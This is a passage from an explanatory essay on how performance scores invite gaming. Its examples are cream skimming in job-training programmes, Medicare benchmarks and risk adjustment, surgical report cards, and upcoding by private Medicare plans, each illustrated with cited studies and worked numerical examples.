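Some evidence suggests that centres did skim. A Tennessee study cited by Heckman and colleagues predicted that 61.6% of trainees would have been placed in jobs, rather than 70.7%, if eligible people had taken part at random. But centres' choices may not explain the whole difference, because people also choose whether to apply, and many of the least educated had never heard of the programme. Better evidence comes from the stage after acceptance, when staff had most influence. Among accepted applicants, Black people, people without a high-school diploma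 and people from poorer families were less likely than others to enrol.

Staff did not always follow the incentive, however. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with low expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the most disadvantaged. This was one centre out of more than 600, but it shows that a score's incentives can be weaker than the preferences of the people deciding whom to serve.

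### What the randomised study found

The Department of Labor commissioned a large randomised trial of the programme in the late 1980s. At 16 centres, researchers assigned about 20,000 accepted applicants to a group that could enrol or a control group that could not enrol for 18 months. They asked people about their earnings roughly 18 months after assignment, and asked a smaller sample again at roughly 30 months.

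A trial can measure a group's average gain but not any one person's. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) therefore divided the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping groups by traits such as age, schooling and training centre. For each group, they compared the average gain with the short-run results that would have counted towards a centre's score. If the official measures had worked well, the groups with the best short-run results would have gained the most.

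Short-run scores generally didn't predict long-run gains. Among women, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving was associated with a $578 smaller earnings gain over 18 months, although chance could explain this (p = 0.06). The results for men were more encouraging. Groups with higher employment three months after leaving tended to have larger earnings gains over 30 months (also p = 0.06). No measure explained more than an eighth of the variation in gains between groups, partly because the trial measured each group's gain imprecisely, which would make even a good measure look weak. But of six other studies that compared short-run scores with long-run gains, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable of the six examined a programme that trained similar people for a single occupation.

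The researchers also used the trial to estimate how cream skimming affects the total gain from training. They ranked the people in each arm by earnings and assumed that training changes nobody's place in the ranking, so the median woman offered training would otherwise have earned the same as the median woman in the control group. On this assumption, women in the bottom fifth earned nothing over 18 months with or without training. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles the gain was roughly constant at about $800, and it was larger in the top tenth. Choosing among women in the middle would therefore have made little difference to the total gain, while serving only the bottom fifth would have produced almost no gain within 18 months.

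Women on welfare gained an estimated $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947, so turning away welfare recipients would have reduced the total gain. Among men, however, those who already had jobs gained $2,839 over 18 months, compared with $719 for the unemployed, so favouring men in work would have increased the total gain. Most other differences between groups were too uncertain to interpret.

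In 2002 Heckman and colleagues called the efficiency effects small, but by 2011 they were more cautious and wrote that the data made no "loud statement in either direction". The later wording fits the evidence better, because the estimates were too imprecise to rule out substantial effects. The trial also included only people whom centres had already accepted, and in Corpus Christi that was only about a third of applicants. It also could not show whether the performance standards made staff work harder, a benefit that might have outweighed the harm from poor selection.

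### Estimating the baseline

The trial covered 16 of the programme's 620 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate that Courty and Marschke cite, cost more than $21 million. At that rate, a trial of every centre would have cost more than $800 million. The results would also have arrived too late to reward managers for their recent work. The 16 centres were volunteers, because too many refused when the organisers tried to choose centres at random.

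A cheaper version is a randomised holdout, in which a provider withholds its service from a random share of the people it would otherwise serve and compares the two groups. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gain, but a small provider's estimate will be very imprecise. If the clinic treated only 50 of its 100 people, it would have ten fewer successes, and the estimate of its 20-point gain would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points. A good clinic could easily appear to have no effect. Holdouts are therefore better suited to services with many users, or to testing a whole programme, than to ranking small providers.

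A holdout also measures the gain over whatever people do instead. Applicants barred from the federal programme could look for training elsewhere, so a centre surrounded by good alternatives would show a small gain even if it taught well. That gain is the right measure for a funder deciding whether the centre adds anything, but it is a poor guide to how well the centre teaches.

Evaluators can avoid withholding a service by using a matched comparison group. They find people who resemble the trainees in age, schooling and work history but did not enrol, and use those people's earnings as the baseline. Courty and Marschke warn that the two groups may still differ in motivation and other traits that the records do not show. Suppose that, without training, 80% of motivated applicants would find work and 60% of the others would, and that the two kinds look the same in the records. The comparison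 group contains equal numbers of each, so 70% of it finds work. A centre that enrolled only motivated people and taught them nothing would appear to raise employment by ten percentage points. The centre therefore still gains by choosing people whose job prospects are better than their records suggest. A similar problem complicates the dispute over what traditional Medicare would have spent on members of private plans.

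The easiest baseline to obtain is past results, either those of the people served or those of the provider. The Workforce Investment Act at first included a measure that compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. Courty and Marschke thought it might reduce cream skimming, since people whose earnings were high both before and after would no longer add to the score. But people often seek training just after losing a job or some of their income, and many would have recovered without it. If someone who usually earns $1,500 a month enrols while earning $500 and would have been back at $1,400 six months later anyway, the programme gets credit for a $900 rise that it did not cause. Heckman and colleagues call gains measured this way "highly misleading". The measure also rewards centres for enrolling people when their earnings are lowest.

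A provider's own past results can be just as misleading when conditions change. Under the new act, states negotiated targets based largely on earlier performance and generally built in improvement each year, so targets rose even as jobs became harder to find. Heckman and colleagues report that over the first three years, the average target rose from 66.44% to 70.94% while average unemployment rose from 3.94% to 5.35%.

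Even in a stable economy, this kind of baseline penalises success. If good results this year raise next year's target, a provider has a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. A regulator can promise not to raise the target, but the promise only works if providers believe it.

### Accountable care organisations

Medicare's accountable care organisations show how much money can depend on these choices. These organisations are groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers that take joint responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a set of patients in traditional Medicare. In the largest scheme, the Medicare Shared Savings Program, the government compares these patients' costs with a benchmark. The organisation keeps part of the savings if costs are far enough below the benchmark and the care meets quality standards.

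The scheme originally based the benchmark on what the organisation's own patients had cost in the three years before its contract, updated for general growth in spending. Medicare recalculates the benchmark for each new contract, so savings under one contract reduce the benchmark for the next. Suppose an organisation keeps half of any savings, its next benchmark will be the average of the last three years' costs, and the new contract will last five years. If it saves an extra $300 per patient in one of those three years, it earns $150. But the new benchmark falls by $100 in each of the next five years, so the organisation loses $250 in payments and ends up $100 per patient worse off than if it had not made the saving.

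Medicare has since weakened this ratchet. In 2017 it began mixing average regional spending into the benchmarks of organisations renewing their contracts, and for contracts starting in 2024 or later it can add back part of an organisation's earlier savings. But a regional average gives organisations a reason to choose member practices whose patients already cost less than average. Suppose patients in a region cost $10,000 a year on average, and Medicare sets the benchmark halfway between that figure and an organisation's own past costs. A practice whose patients have always cost $9,000 would have a benchmark of $9,500, so it would appear to save $500 per patient without changing anything. A practice whose patients cost $11,000 would have a benchmark of $10,500 and would need to cut $500 per patient to break even.

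Organisations appear to have responded to this incentive. Lyu, Chernew and McWilliams (2023), in *Benchmarking Changes and Selective Participation in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, found that participation shifted after 2017 towards providers whose spending was already low for their region. Cheaper organisations joined, more expensive ones left, and those that stayed shifted their membership towards cheaper practices. Some of the savings measured against the new benchmarks would therefore have existed without the scheme.

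Medicare could avoid both problems by setting the benchmark's growth rate in advance, regardless of what the organisation or its neighbours later spend. Contracts starting in 2024 or later partly do this, so an organisation's savings have less effect on its future benchmarks. However, a growth rate set in advance is only a forecast of what would have happened. If a cheaper drug lowers costs across the country, every organisation will appear to have saved money, and a new treatment that raises costs will have the opposite effect.

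## Does risk adjustment end selection or move it?

Risk adjustment removes the reward for selecting on traits in the formula, but a clinic's doctors may know things about their patients that the formula leaves out. Suppose ten of the 20 hard cases have a 60% chance of success and the other ten have a 20% chance, for an average of 40%. The doctors can tell the two groups apart at the first visit, but the health authority can't, so it expects 40% of the hard cases to succeed, as at other clinics.

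| Patients treated | Successes | Expected successes | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 76 | 1.053 |
| 80 easy only | 72 | 68 | 1.059 |
| 80 easy and the better ten hard cases | 78 | 72 | 1.083 |

Refusing only the worse ten of the 20 hard cases raises the ratio much more than refusing all 20, and it raises the number of successes above expectation from four to six. If treatment adds 20 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, the ten people turned away have no chance without it, and successes across all 100 people fall from 80 to 78.

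This is residual selection, or selection on traits that predict results but are missing from the formula. It can even lead a clinic to prefer hard cases. Each hard case with a 60% chance of success adds 0.2 successes above expectation, compared with 0.05 for an easy case, so the clinic does best by seeking out people who look harder to treat than they are. An observer who checked only the share of hard cases might see it rise and conclude that selection had stopped.

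### Medicare's 2004 reform

Medicare created this incentive on a large scale in 2004, when it began basing its payments to private plans on members' illnesses. Brown and colleagues argue that the reform could have left the government no better off, because medical costs vary more among ill people than among healthy people, most of whom cost little. Among people with the same serious diagnosis, some need routine check-ups and others need months in hospital, so an insurer that attracts the milder cases can keep much of the large payment it receives for each one.

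An insurer can make at most about $3,500 on someone with a risk score of 0.5, because that is the whole payment. Thomas Scully, who from 2001 to 2003 ran the agency that administers Medicare, later said that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000". An insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2 would make more than $5,000 on each of the others, and with a score of 5 it would make more than $9,000.

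Brown and colleagues illustrate the argument with three equally common kinds of people. Before the reform, the government pays the average cost of all three for each person. Afterwards, it pays the average cost of people with a cancer diagnosis for those who have one, and the average cost of people without a diagnosis for the rest. An overpayment is the amount by which the payment exceeds what the person would have cost in traditional Medicare.

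| | No diagnosis | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Insurer's cost of attracting this group | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment before reform | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Overpayment before reform | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Insurer's profit before reform | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment after reform | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Overpayment after reform | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Insurer's profit after reform | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

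The insurer switches from healthy people to people whose cancer is in remission. Its members now look much sicker in their records, but the government overpays by 3.5 for each of them instead of 3. The insurer's profit also falls, from 2 to 1.5, because they are harder to find than healthy people and part of the government's money pays for the search.

This outcome depends on the costs assumed. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the insurer still seeks out the cheaper group, but the overpayment falls to 2.5. The remaining selection cancels the formula's benefit only if costs vary enough among people with the same score and insurers can identify the low-cost ones without spending too much.

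To test the theory, Brown and colleagues used a national survey linked to Medicare's records, covering more than 55,000 people between 1994 and 2006. Private plans did not report what their members cost, so the researchers took people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare, which recorded their costs and diagnoses, and compared those who joined a private plan the next year with those who stayed. For the years before 2004, they calculated the score each person would have had under the new formula.

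Before the reform, people who joined private plans had risk scores 0.305 lower than those who stayed. Afterwards the gap narrowed by 0.106, about a third. Joiners had also cost $2,847 a year less than stayers before the reform, but this difference hardly changed as their scores rose. Joiners therefore became $1,218 cheaper relative to their scores. The new formula would have predicted the costs of earlier joiners almost exactly, but it overstated the costs of those who joined once payments depended on it.

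The $1,218 estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about $30 to $2,400), because only 464 of the roughly 1,500 people who switched did so after the reform. A much larger dataset supports the finding that overall costs did not converge. In more than eight million hospital records from 12 states, patients in private plans had bills about $1,500 lower than other Medicare patients before 2004, and the gap narrowed by only $85 afterwards.

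The law required plans to accept every applicant in their area, so insurers could select only by influencing who applied and who stayed. One of Medicare's categories combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the reform, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. An insurer could achieve that by advertising to women.

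Brown and colleagues also found that good health was more strongly associated with satisfaction in private plans than in traditional Medicare, and that members in poor health were especially likely to leave. Insurers may have looked after their healthy members better, but ill people may also dislike plans that restrict their choice of doctor, so the selection that remains after risk adjustment need not be intentional.

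### The dispute over overpayments

Even if residual selection grew, the reform could have saved money by paying less for healthy people. In their 2011 working paper, Brown and colleagues reported that overpayments rose after the reform and reached $30 billion in 2006, nearly 8% of Medicare's spending. In the published version, they concluded more cautiously that there is no evidence of a net reduction. Medicare raised its payments to private plans for other reasons at the same time, so any estimate depends on a guess about how those payments would have grown without the reform. The researchers estimate that overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for each new member and fell by $700 for each member of the larger group who had joined earlier, with wide margins of error.

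They also used deaths as a substitute for costs, since Medicare records deaths for everyone. Members of private plans were less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare. Adjusting for the old formula removed about three-quarters of that difference before the reform, while adjusting for the new formula removed less than 30% afterwards. This suggests that plans were selecting more strongly on traits outside the formula, but the comparison may make the old formula look better than it was, because it relied heavily on age, which predicts death much better than it predicts spending.

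In *How much favorable selection is left in Medicare Advantage*, Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2015) reached the opposite conclusion, that the rules Medicare introduced from 2004 to limit selection had markedly reduced overpayments. Three of the same researchers, McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse (2012), had earlier found less selection in 2007–08 than in 2004–06.

The studies cover different periods. Brown and colleagues' data end in 2006, when the new formula still determined only 75% of the risk score. More importantly, Medicare's payments to private plans kept rising. Leaving selection aside, Brown and colleagues put them at 108% of traditional Medicare's costs in 2004–06 and at 113% to 114% in 2007–09. An insurer that receives much more than the average cost of care has less reason to select its members. In the three-person example, if every payment rose by 20%, the insurer would make 4.8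 by accepting all three people and 3.4 by seeking out only the one in remission. Membership of private plans did grow by 63% between 2006 and 2010. If higher payments explain the decline in selection, the government achieved that decline by overpaying for everyone.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation. MedPAC examined all Medicare members' records for 2007 and 2008 and, after accounting for people's risk scores, found almost as much selection as Brown and colleagues had found for the earlier years.

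The two groups also interpret the remaining selection differently. Newhouse and colleagues think at least some of it reflects lasting differences between private plans and traditional Medicare rather than new strategies by insurers. The government pays the same amount either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If healthy people mind restricted networks less, policing advertisements would do little.

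*The Comparative Advantage of Medicare Advantage* (Newhouse, Landrum and colleagues, 2018) found little sign that two insurers were attracting people with particular diseases in 2012–13. This is evidence against targeting by disease, but an insurer could attract the usual number of people with heart disease and still get those who cost the least to treat.

People with lower medical costs continued to join private plans. According to The Incidental Economist's *Medicare Advantage's favorable selection*, a study by Morrisey and colleagues found that in every year from 1999 to 2008, joiners cost less than people in traditional Medicare, and leavers cost more. Researchers still disagree about how closely payments followed those differences. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, a 2026 study by staff of the insurer Humana, notes that estimates still vary between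 studies and over time. There is stronger evidence that residual selection occurred than that it cancelled out the savings from the reform.

Residual selection can also distort the formula, because Medicare recalculates the weights from the costs of people in traditional Medicare. Suppose everyone in the example whose cancer is in remission joins a private plan. The only cancer patients left in traditional Medicare cost 13 each, so Medicare raises its payment for cancer from 9.5 to 13, and the overpayment for each person in remission doubles from 3.5 to 7.

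Brown and colleagues suggest doing the reverse. If people with a disease start moving from traditional Medicare to private plans, Medicare could take this as a sign that it is overpaying for the disease and cut the payment. It could also let the weight for a disease depend on the patient's sex, which would remove the advantage of enrolling women with cancer. Each trait added to the formula removes one opportunity for selection, but insurers can look for others among the traits still left out.

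### Surgical report cards

Doctors face a similar incentive when a regulator publishes their results. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. The state added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing both.

In 1994 Edward Hannan and his colleagues reported on all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery on its own in New York between 1989 and 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. Patients' recorded risks increased over the same years, so the risk-adjusted rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that between 1987 and 1992, deaths among elderly patients within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and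 by 19% nationally.

But in one survey from the 1990s, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

A surgeon may have reason to avoid high-risk patients even if the risk-adjustment formula is right on average. An operation with a 20% risk of death adds about eight times as much variance to a surgeon's death count as one with a 2% risk (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, against 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02). Surgeons who do few operations can fall to the bottom of the rankings through bad luck, and the damage to their reputation may outweigh the benefit of an equally lucky year. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives this as one motive for selection. It adds that poor surgeons have another, because they can more easily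 pass for good ones by operating only on patients who would do well with almost any surgeon.

### Counting everyone who had a heart attack

Hannan's and Peterson's studies both measured deaths among people who had the operation. Better surgery would lower that death rate, but so would operating on healthier people. To separate the two explanations, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, an at-risk population whose makeup the report cards could not change. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can decline them, but a heart attack is an emergency and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive.

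The researchers used Medicare records for 1.77 million heart-attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients between 1987 and 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured illness by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before admission.

Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier by this measure. Their average hospital costs in the previous year fell by 7% between 1990 and 1994, while those in other states stayed level. Among heart-attack patients, the same measure rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states, so the population at risk had not become healthier. The death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states, which roughly matches Peterson's result. Dranove and colleagues attribute this fall in deaths to selection.

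Among the sicker heart-attack patients, those 29% who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.1 percentage points relative to other states. Among healthier patients it fell by 0.2 points, a difference of 2.3 points between the groups. The average readmission rate was 9.4%. Second heart attacks also became more common among the sicker patients. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but there was no significant change in the other.

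Sicker patients were about as likely to have bypass surgery as before, while healthier ones became more likely to have it. But the share of sicker patients who had angioplasty fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. In this procedure, a doctor opens a blocked artery from the inside with a small balloon. Fewer sicker patients also had their arteries examined within a day of admission.

These changes seem too small to explain all the harm. Even if every missing angioplasty had caused one readmission, that would account for at most 1.7 of the 2.1 points. Dranove and colleagues point to delays in treatment and other changes in practice that their data could not show. The harm persisted when they used only neighbouring states for comparison or allowed for earlier trends in New York and Pennsylvania, although the net increase shrank to about 1.5 points.

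The report cards may also have done some good. Severely ill heart-attack patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But hospital spending rose, healthier patients benefited little and sicker ones fared much worse, so the researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good in their early years.

### The case for the report cards

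Peterson and colleagues found no evidence that the report cards had reduced access to surgery. An elderly New Yorker's chance of a bypass after a heart attack rose, and the share of resident bypass patients who left the state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. These results are compatible with those of Dranove and colleagues, because the average chance of a bypass can rise even if only healthier patients benefit.

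The studies disagree more directly about whether surgeons were taking healthier patients. Hannan's figures show patients' risks increasing, while Dranove and colleagues' show bypass patients becoming healthier. Hannan used detailed clinical information, but it came from the hospitals whose scores depended on it. Dranove and colleagues used patients' past hospital costs, which are a cruder guide to health but which surgeons could not alter. The costs are therefore better evidence of selection, at least among the elderly, but weaker evidence that selection explains the whole improvement. The average past costs of bypass patients fell by only 4% to 5% relative to other states, whereas their death rate fell by nearly a tenth, so surgery may well have improved too.

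Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured only short-run effects. Their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, which gave weak surgeons little time to improve or stop operating. Some later evidence is more favourable. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card. This would protect patients if those surgeons were bad at their work, but some may have been accepting patients whose risks the formula missed.

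*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan, 2003) covers Medicare patients in several regions between 1994 and 1999. Risk-adjusted death rates were lower in regions that published results or ran formal programmes to improve surgery. They fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region to start such a programme during those years. This suggests a lasting benefit, but the study again counted only people who had the operation.

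### Excluding the hardest cases

If a formula cannot adjust properly for the hardest cases, a regulator can leave them out of the score. New York tried this with angioplasty, for which it also published death rates. In cardiogenic shock, the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) reports that more than 40% of patients who have an angioplasty while in shock die, compared with about 0.6% of those who have a planned one. In 2006, New York began a trial that left patients in shock out of the score, and it made the change permanent in 2008.

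McCabe and colleagues compared 45,977 heart-attack patients in shock before and after the change, about a quarter of them in New York and the rest in four other states, according to NEJM. In New York, the share who had an angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the chance of treatment rose by 28% there and 9% in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). The adjusted risk of death fell by 24% in New York and 9% elsewhere.

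These figures suggest that the exclusion helped, but extra treatment cannot explain the whole fall in deaths. Applied to New York's starting rates, they imply about six more angioplasties and seven fewer deaths per 100 patients than if the state had followed the trend in the others. Even if every extra angioplasty had saved a life, that would explain a fall of only about six deaths per 100 patients.

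The Will Rogers phenomenon could explain part of the difference. Once patients in shock no longer counted, doctors had a reason to record shock in borderline cases, and these milder patients would raise the shock group's treatment rate and lower its death rate. Zimmet notes that after the exclusion, New York doctors made more use of a heart test that could show a patient in shock qualified to be left out, even though its use among heart-attack patients in general was declining. Doctors may have been using the test to get borderline cases excluded, or only to document genuine ones.

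Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, cast more doubt on the effect of the exclusion. They matched 1,063 New York patients in shock with similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish death rates. Between 2002–05 and 2008–11, the share who had an angioplasty rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York and from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan, so New York fell further behind. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. McCabe and colleagues studied far more patients, but because the two studies conflict, it is hard to credit the exclusion with much of the increase in treatment.

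New York made a second exclusion in 2010, for selected patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest and were in a coma. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, found no resulting change in treatment or deaths. Before the exclusion, heart-attack patients with cardiac arrest were 21% less likely to have an angioplasty in New York than in other states, and afterwards they were still 18% less likely. The study counted all such patients, including many whom the exclusion did not cover, so it could have missed a small effect on those who were covered.

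Doctors may also avoid risky patients earlier, at the angiogram, a test done before an angioplasty to show where the arteries are blocked. Finding a blockage puts pressure on doctors to treat it. Penn LDI's *Impact of Public Reporting of Cardiovascular Outcomes on a Non-Reported Procedure* describes a study of 50,000 people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published angioplasty results, were 16% less likely to have an angiogram than patients in nearby states that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Death rates were similar.

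If the health authority stops counting the clinic's hard cases, the clinic no longer loses points for treating them, but it also faces no penalty for treating them badly. It can also raise its score by reclassifying failed easy cases as hard. With only the 80 easy cases counted, its ratio of actual to expected successes is 72/68, or 1.059. Moving two of its eight failures into the excluded group would reduce the expected successes to 66.3 and raise the ratio to 1.086.

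### Scoring the illness instead of the operation

Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, whether or not they have an operation, much as survival figures for a transplant waiting list include patients who never receive an organ. The researchers found no robust evidence of selection in California and Wisconsin, which had already published hospital death rates by illness. Heart failure after a heart attack fell by 0.6 percentage points there relative to other states. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because those reports used less detailed data and may have had little influence on doctors.

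Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt (2018), in *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*, also recommend this approach. They describe a study in which heart-attack patients who had an angioplasty were less likely to die in states that published the results. Heart-attack patients as a whole were more likely to die in those states, because mortality was higher among those who did not have the procedure. States differ in many ways besides what they publish, but a report on angioplasties alone would have made the states with higher overall mortality look better.

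A report on heart attacks would still miss many operations, because only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients in 1994 had recently had a heart attack. To cover the rest, a regulator would have to identify everyone whose heart disease was bad enough for surgery. Scoring by illness also holds a surgeon partly responsible for the work of ambulance crews and intensive-care staff. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a patient's survival depends on all of them, but it makes the score a better guide to hospitals than to surgeons.

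Another option is to stop publishing the results and share them only among doctors and hospitals, as Michigan does for angioplasty. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that outcomes there improved and that doctors were less reluctant to treat risky patients. Patients would lose little information that they use, since only 3% of those in a New York survey had looked at the published angioplasty results. But colleagues would still see each doctor's death rate, and in a survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts, 59% said colleagues had pressed them to avoid high-risk procedures for fear of a bad outcome.

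## Can the scored party alter the records used to adjust its score?

Risk adjustment relies on records of how ill people are, and the clinic usually writes those records itself. Suppose it treats all 100 people exactly as before but records 20 of the 80 easy cases as hard. The health authority sees 60 easy and 40 hard cases, so it expects 67 successes (60 × 85% + 40 × 40%) instead of 76. The clinic still has 80 successes, but its ratio of actual to expected successes rises from 1.053 (80/76) to 1.194 (80/67). Refusing all the hard cases would have raised the ratio only to 1.059.

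Upcoding means recording more conditions, or more serious ones, so that people look harder to serve than they are. It can be very profitable for an insurer. In an example from MedPAC, Medicare would have paid a private plan $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. If the plan had also recorded vascular disease, the payment would have risen to $11,630, whether or not he received any treatment for it.

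### Accurate records can also raise payments

Some upcoding is fraud, but a plan can be overpaid even if every diagnosis it records is true. The formula's weights come from traditional Medicare, which pays most doctors for procedures and so gives them little reason to record every illness.

Suppose 20 of every 100 people have a disease that raises their yearly cost from $6,000 to $10,500, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only ten of them. The average cost of the 90 people without a recorded diagnosis is then $6,500, because ten of them are ill. Medicare therefore pays private plans $10,500 for each member with a recorded diagnosis and $6,500 for everyone else. A plan with 100 similar members that records all 20 real cases and no false ones receives $730,000, almost 6% more than the $690,000 their care would cost in traditional Medicare.

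MedPAC uses the term "coding intensity" for the tendency of private plans to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people. The term covers both fraud and thorough record-keeping, which often cannot be distinguished in the available data.

Private plans look for diagnoses by sending nurses to members' homes for health risk assessments and by paying staff to search medical charts for conditions that doctors left off their bills. Some also pay doctors for each diagnosis they submit. MedPAC found 5.7 million condition categories in the 2022 records that appeared only in a health risk assessment, and 9.0 million only in a chart review. No doctor or hospital had recorded treating those conditions that year. Together the two sources added about $34 billion to payments in 2023 and accounted for about half of all coding intensity.

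Owning the doctors' practice also seems to help a scored party raise its patients' risk scores. MedPAC cites a 2025 working paper on patients whose doctors joined corporate primary-care practices. Two years later, their risk scores had risen by 25%, but the patients used no more care, and scores based on their prescriptions had not risen.

### Telling upcoding from selection

A plan with high risk scores may have attracted ill people or may have recorded more conditions for healthy ones. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, separated the two by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, including people in traditional Medicare. Selection determines which people join private plans, but it cannot change the average over the whole county. If the average rises when more people join private plans, the plans must be giving people higher scores than traditional Medicare would, unless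 people's health has changed at the same time:

extra score in private plans = change in county average ÷ change in private plans' share of members

Geruso and Layton applied this to 3,128 counties between 2006 and 2011, when private enrolment was growing quickly but at very different rates from place to place. A 10-percentage-point increase in private plans' share raised a county's average score by 0.64 points, so a person's score was about 6.4% higher in the first year in a private plan than it would have been in traditional Medicare. By the second year the difference may have reached 8.7%. In plans owned by doctors or hospitals, it was about 16%.

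The estimate would be wrong if people's health worsened where private plans were growing. That is unlikely, because a 6.4% increase from worse health would be equivalent to 39% of a county's Medicare population developing diabetes. The timing also points to coding. Someone who joins a private plan in January keeps a score based on the previous year's diagnoses, so extra coding should affect the average only after a delay. Geruso and Layton found no effect in the year people joined and a clear one the year after.

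They found the same pattern among Massachusetts residents who turned 65. The gap in recorded illness between those who would later choose private plans and those who would choose traditional Medicare was stable while both groups had commercial insurance. Once they entered Medicare, recorded illness jumped among those in private plans relative to those in traditional Medicare.

### MedPAC's estimate of overpayments

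In March 2026 MedPAC projected that Medicare would pay private plans $615 billion that year. This is 14%, or $76 billion, more than it would spend if the same people were in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Effect on payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules, before selection and coding | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
| Coding, after Medicare's correction | +4% | +$22 billion |
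| **Total** | **+14%** | **+$76 billion** |

For the first row, MedPAC compares what Medicare pays plans with what traditional Medicare spends on people in the same counties, adjusted to the same risk scores.

To estimate selection, MedPAC compares the costs of people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, before they switched, with the costs their risk scores predicted. Private plans could not have influenced those earlier records. It then estimates how the gap changes as members' costs move back towards the average and some members leave or die. It applies the results to members who never spent a full year in traditional Medicare, matching them by year of joining, eligibility for Medicaid and whether they died soon afterwards. In 2023 it estimated that members would have cost 91% of the predicted amount, so payments based on the prediction were about 10% too high (1 ÷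 0.91 ≈ 1.10).

To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC predicts members' risk scores from their age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution, and attributes the rest of the difference from traditional Medicare to coding. By this method, private plans' scores were 14% too high in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. The law requires Medicare to cut all private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, which leaves the 2026 scores about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04).

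The 2026 figures are projections and could change considerably. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected coding intensity of 16% for 2025, but lowered this to 12% when the 2024 data arrived.

### What would the records have looked like in traditional Medicare?

CMS and the insurers dispute these estimates. In 2025 CMS kept its cut to risk scores at the legal minimum of 5.9% and called it sufficient to reflect differences in coding. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), published by the insurers' trade association AHIP, presents this decision as a rebuttal of MedPAC. The decision is weak evidence against the estimates, because CMS has never cut scores by more than the law requires, even in years when MedPAC and academic researchers found much larger differences.

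According to *MedPAC*, a memo from the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance (Buck, 2026), CMS leaders published their own analysis in early 2026 that put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is what remains after the 5.9% cut, it is about half of MedPAC's 4%. If it is the difference before the cut, Medicare is already correcting too much. In its final payment rules for 2027, CMS (2026) projected that the underlying coding trend would raise private plans' average risk score by 2.5%. This is growth in the plans' own scores, so it isn't directly comparable with MedPAC's estimate of the gap.

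Critics also argue that traditional Medicare records too little. Paragon Health Institute's *Digging into MedPAC's Medicare Advantage Estimates* (2024) says that doctors in traditional Medicare have no incentive to code thoroughly, which leaves some patients' risk scores too low. On this view, private plans' records may be more accurate. MedPAC accepts that incomplete records in traditional Medicare explain part of the gap, but this doesn't remove the overpayment. As the example of the 20 ill people showed, weights based on incomplete records lead to overpayment when a plan's records are complete. The USC Schaeffer Center, replying to MedPAC's critics, adds that MedPAC is estimating how much Medicare would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare, so the right comparison is with the records that traditional Medicare would have produced.

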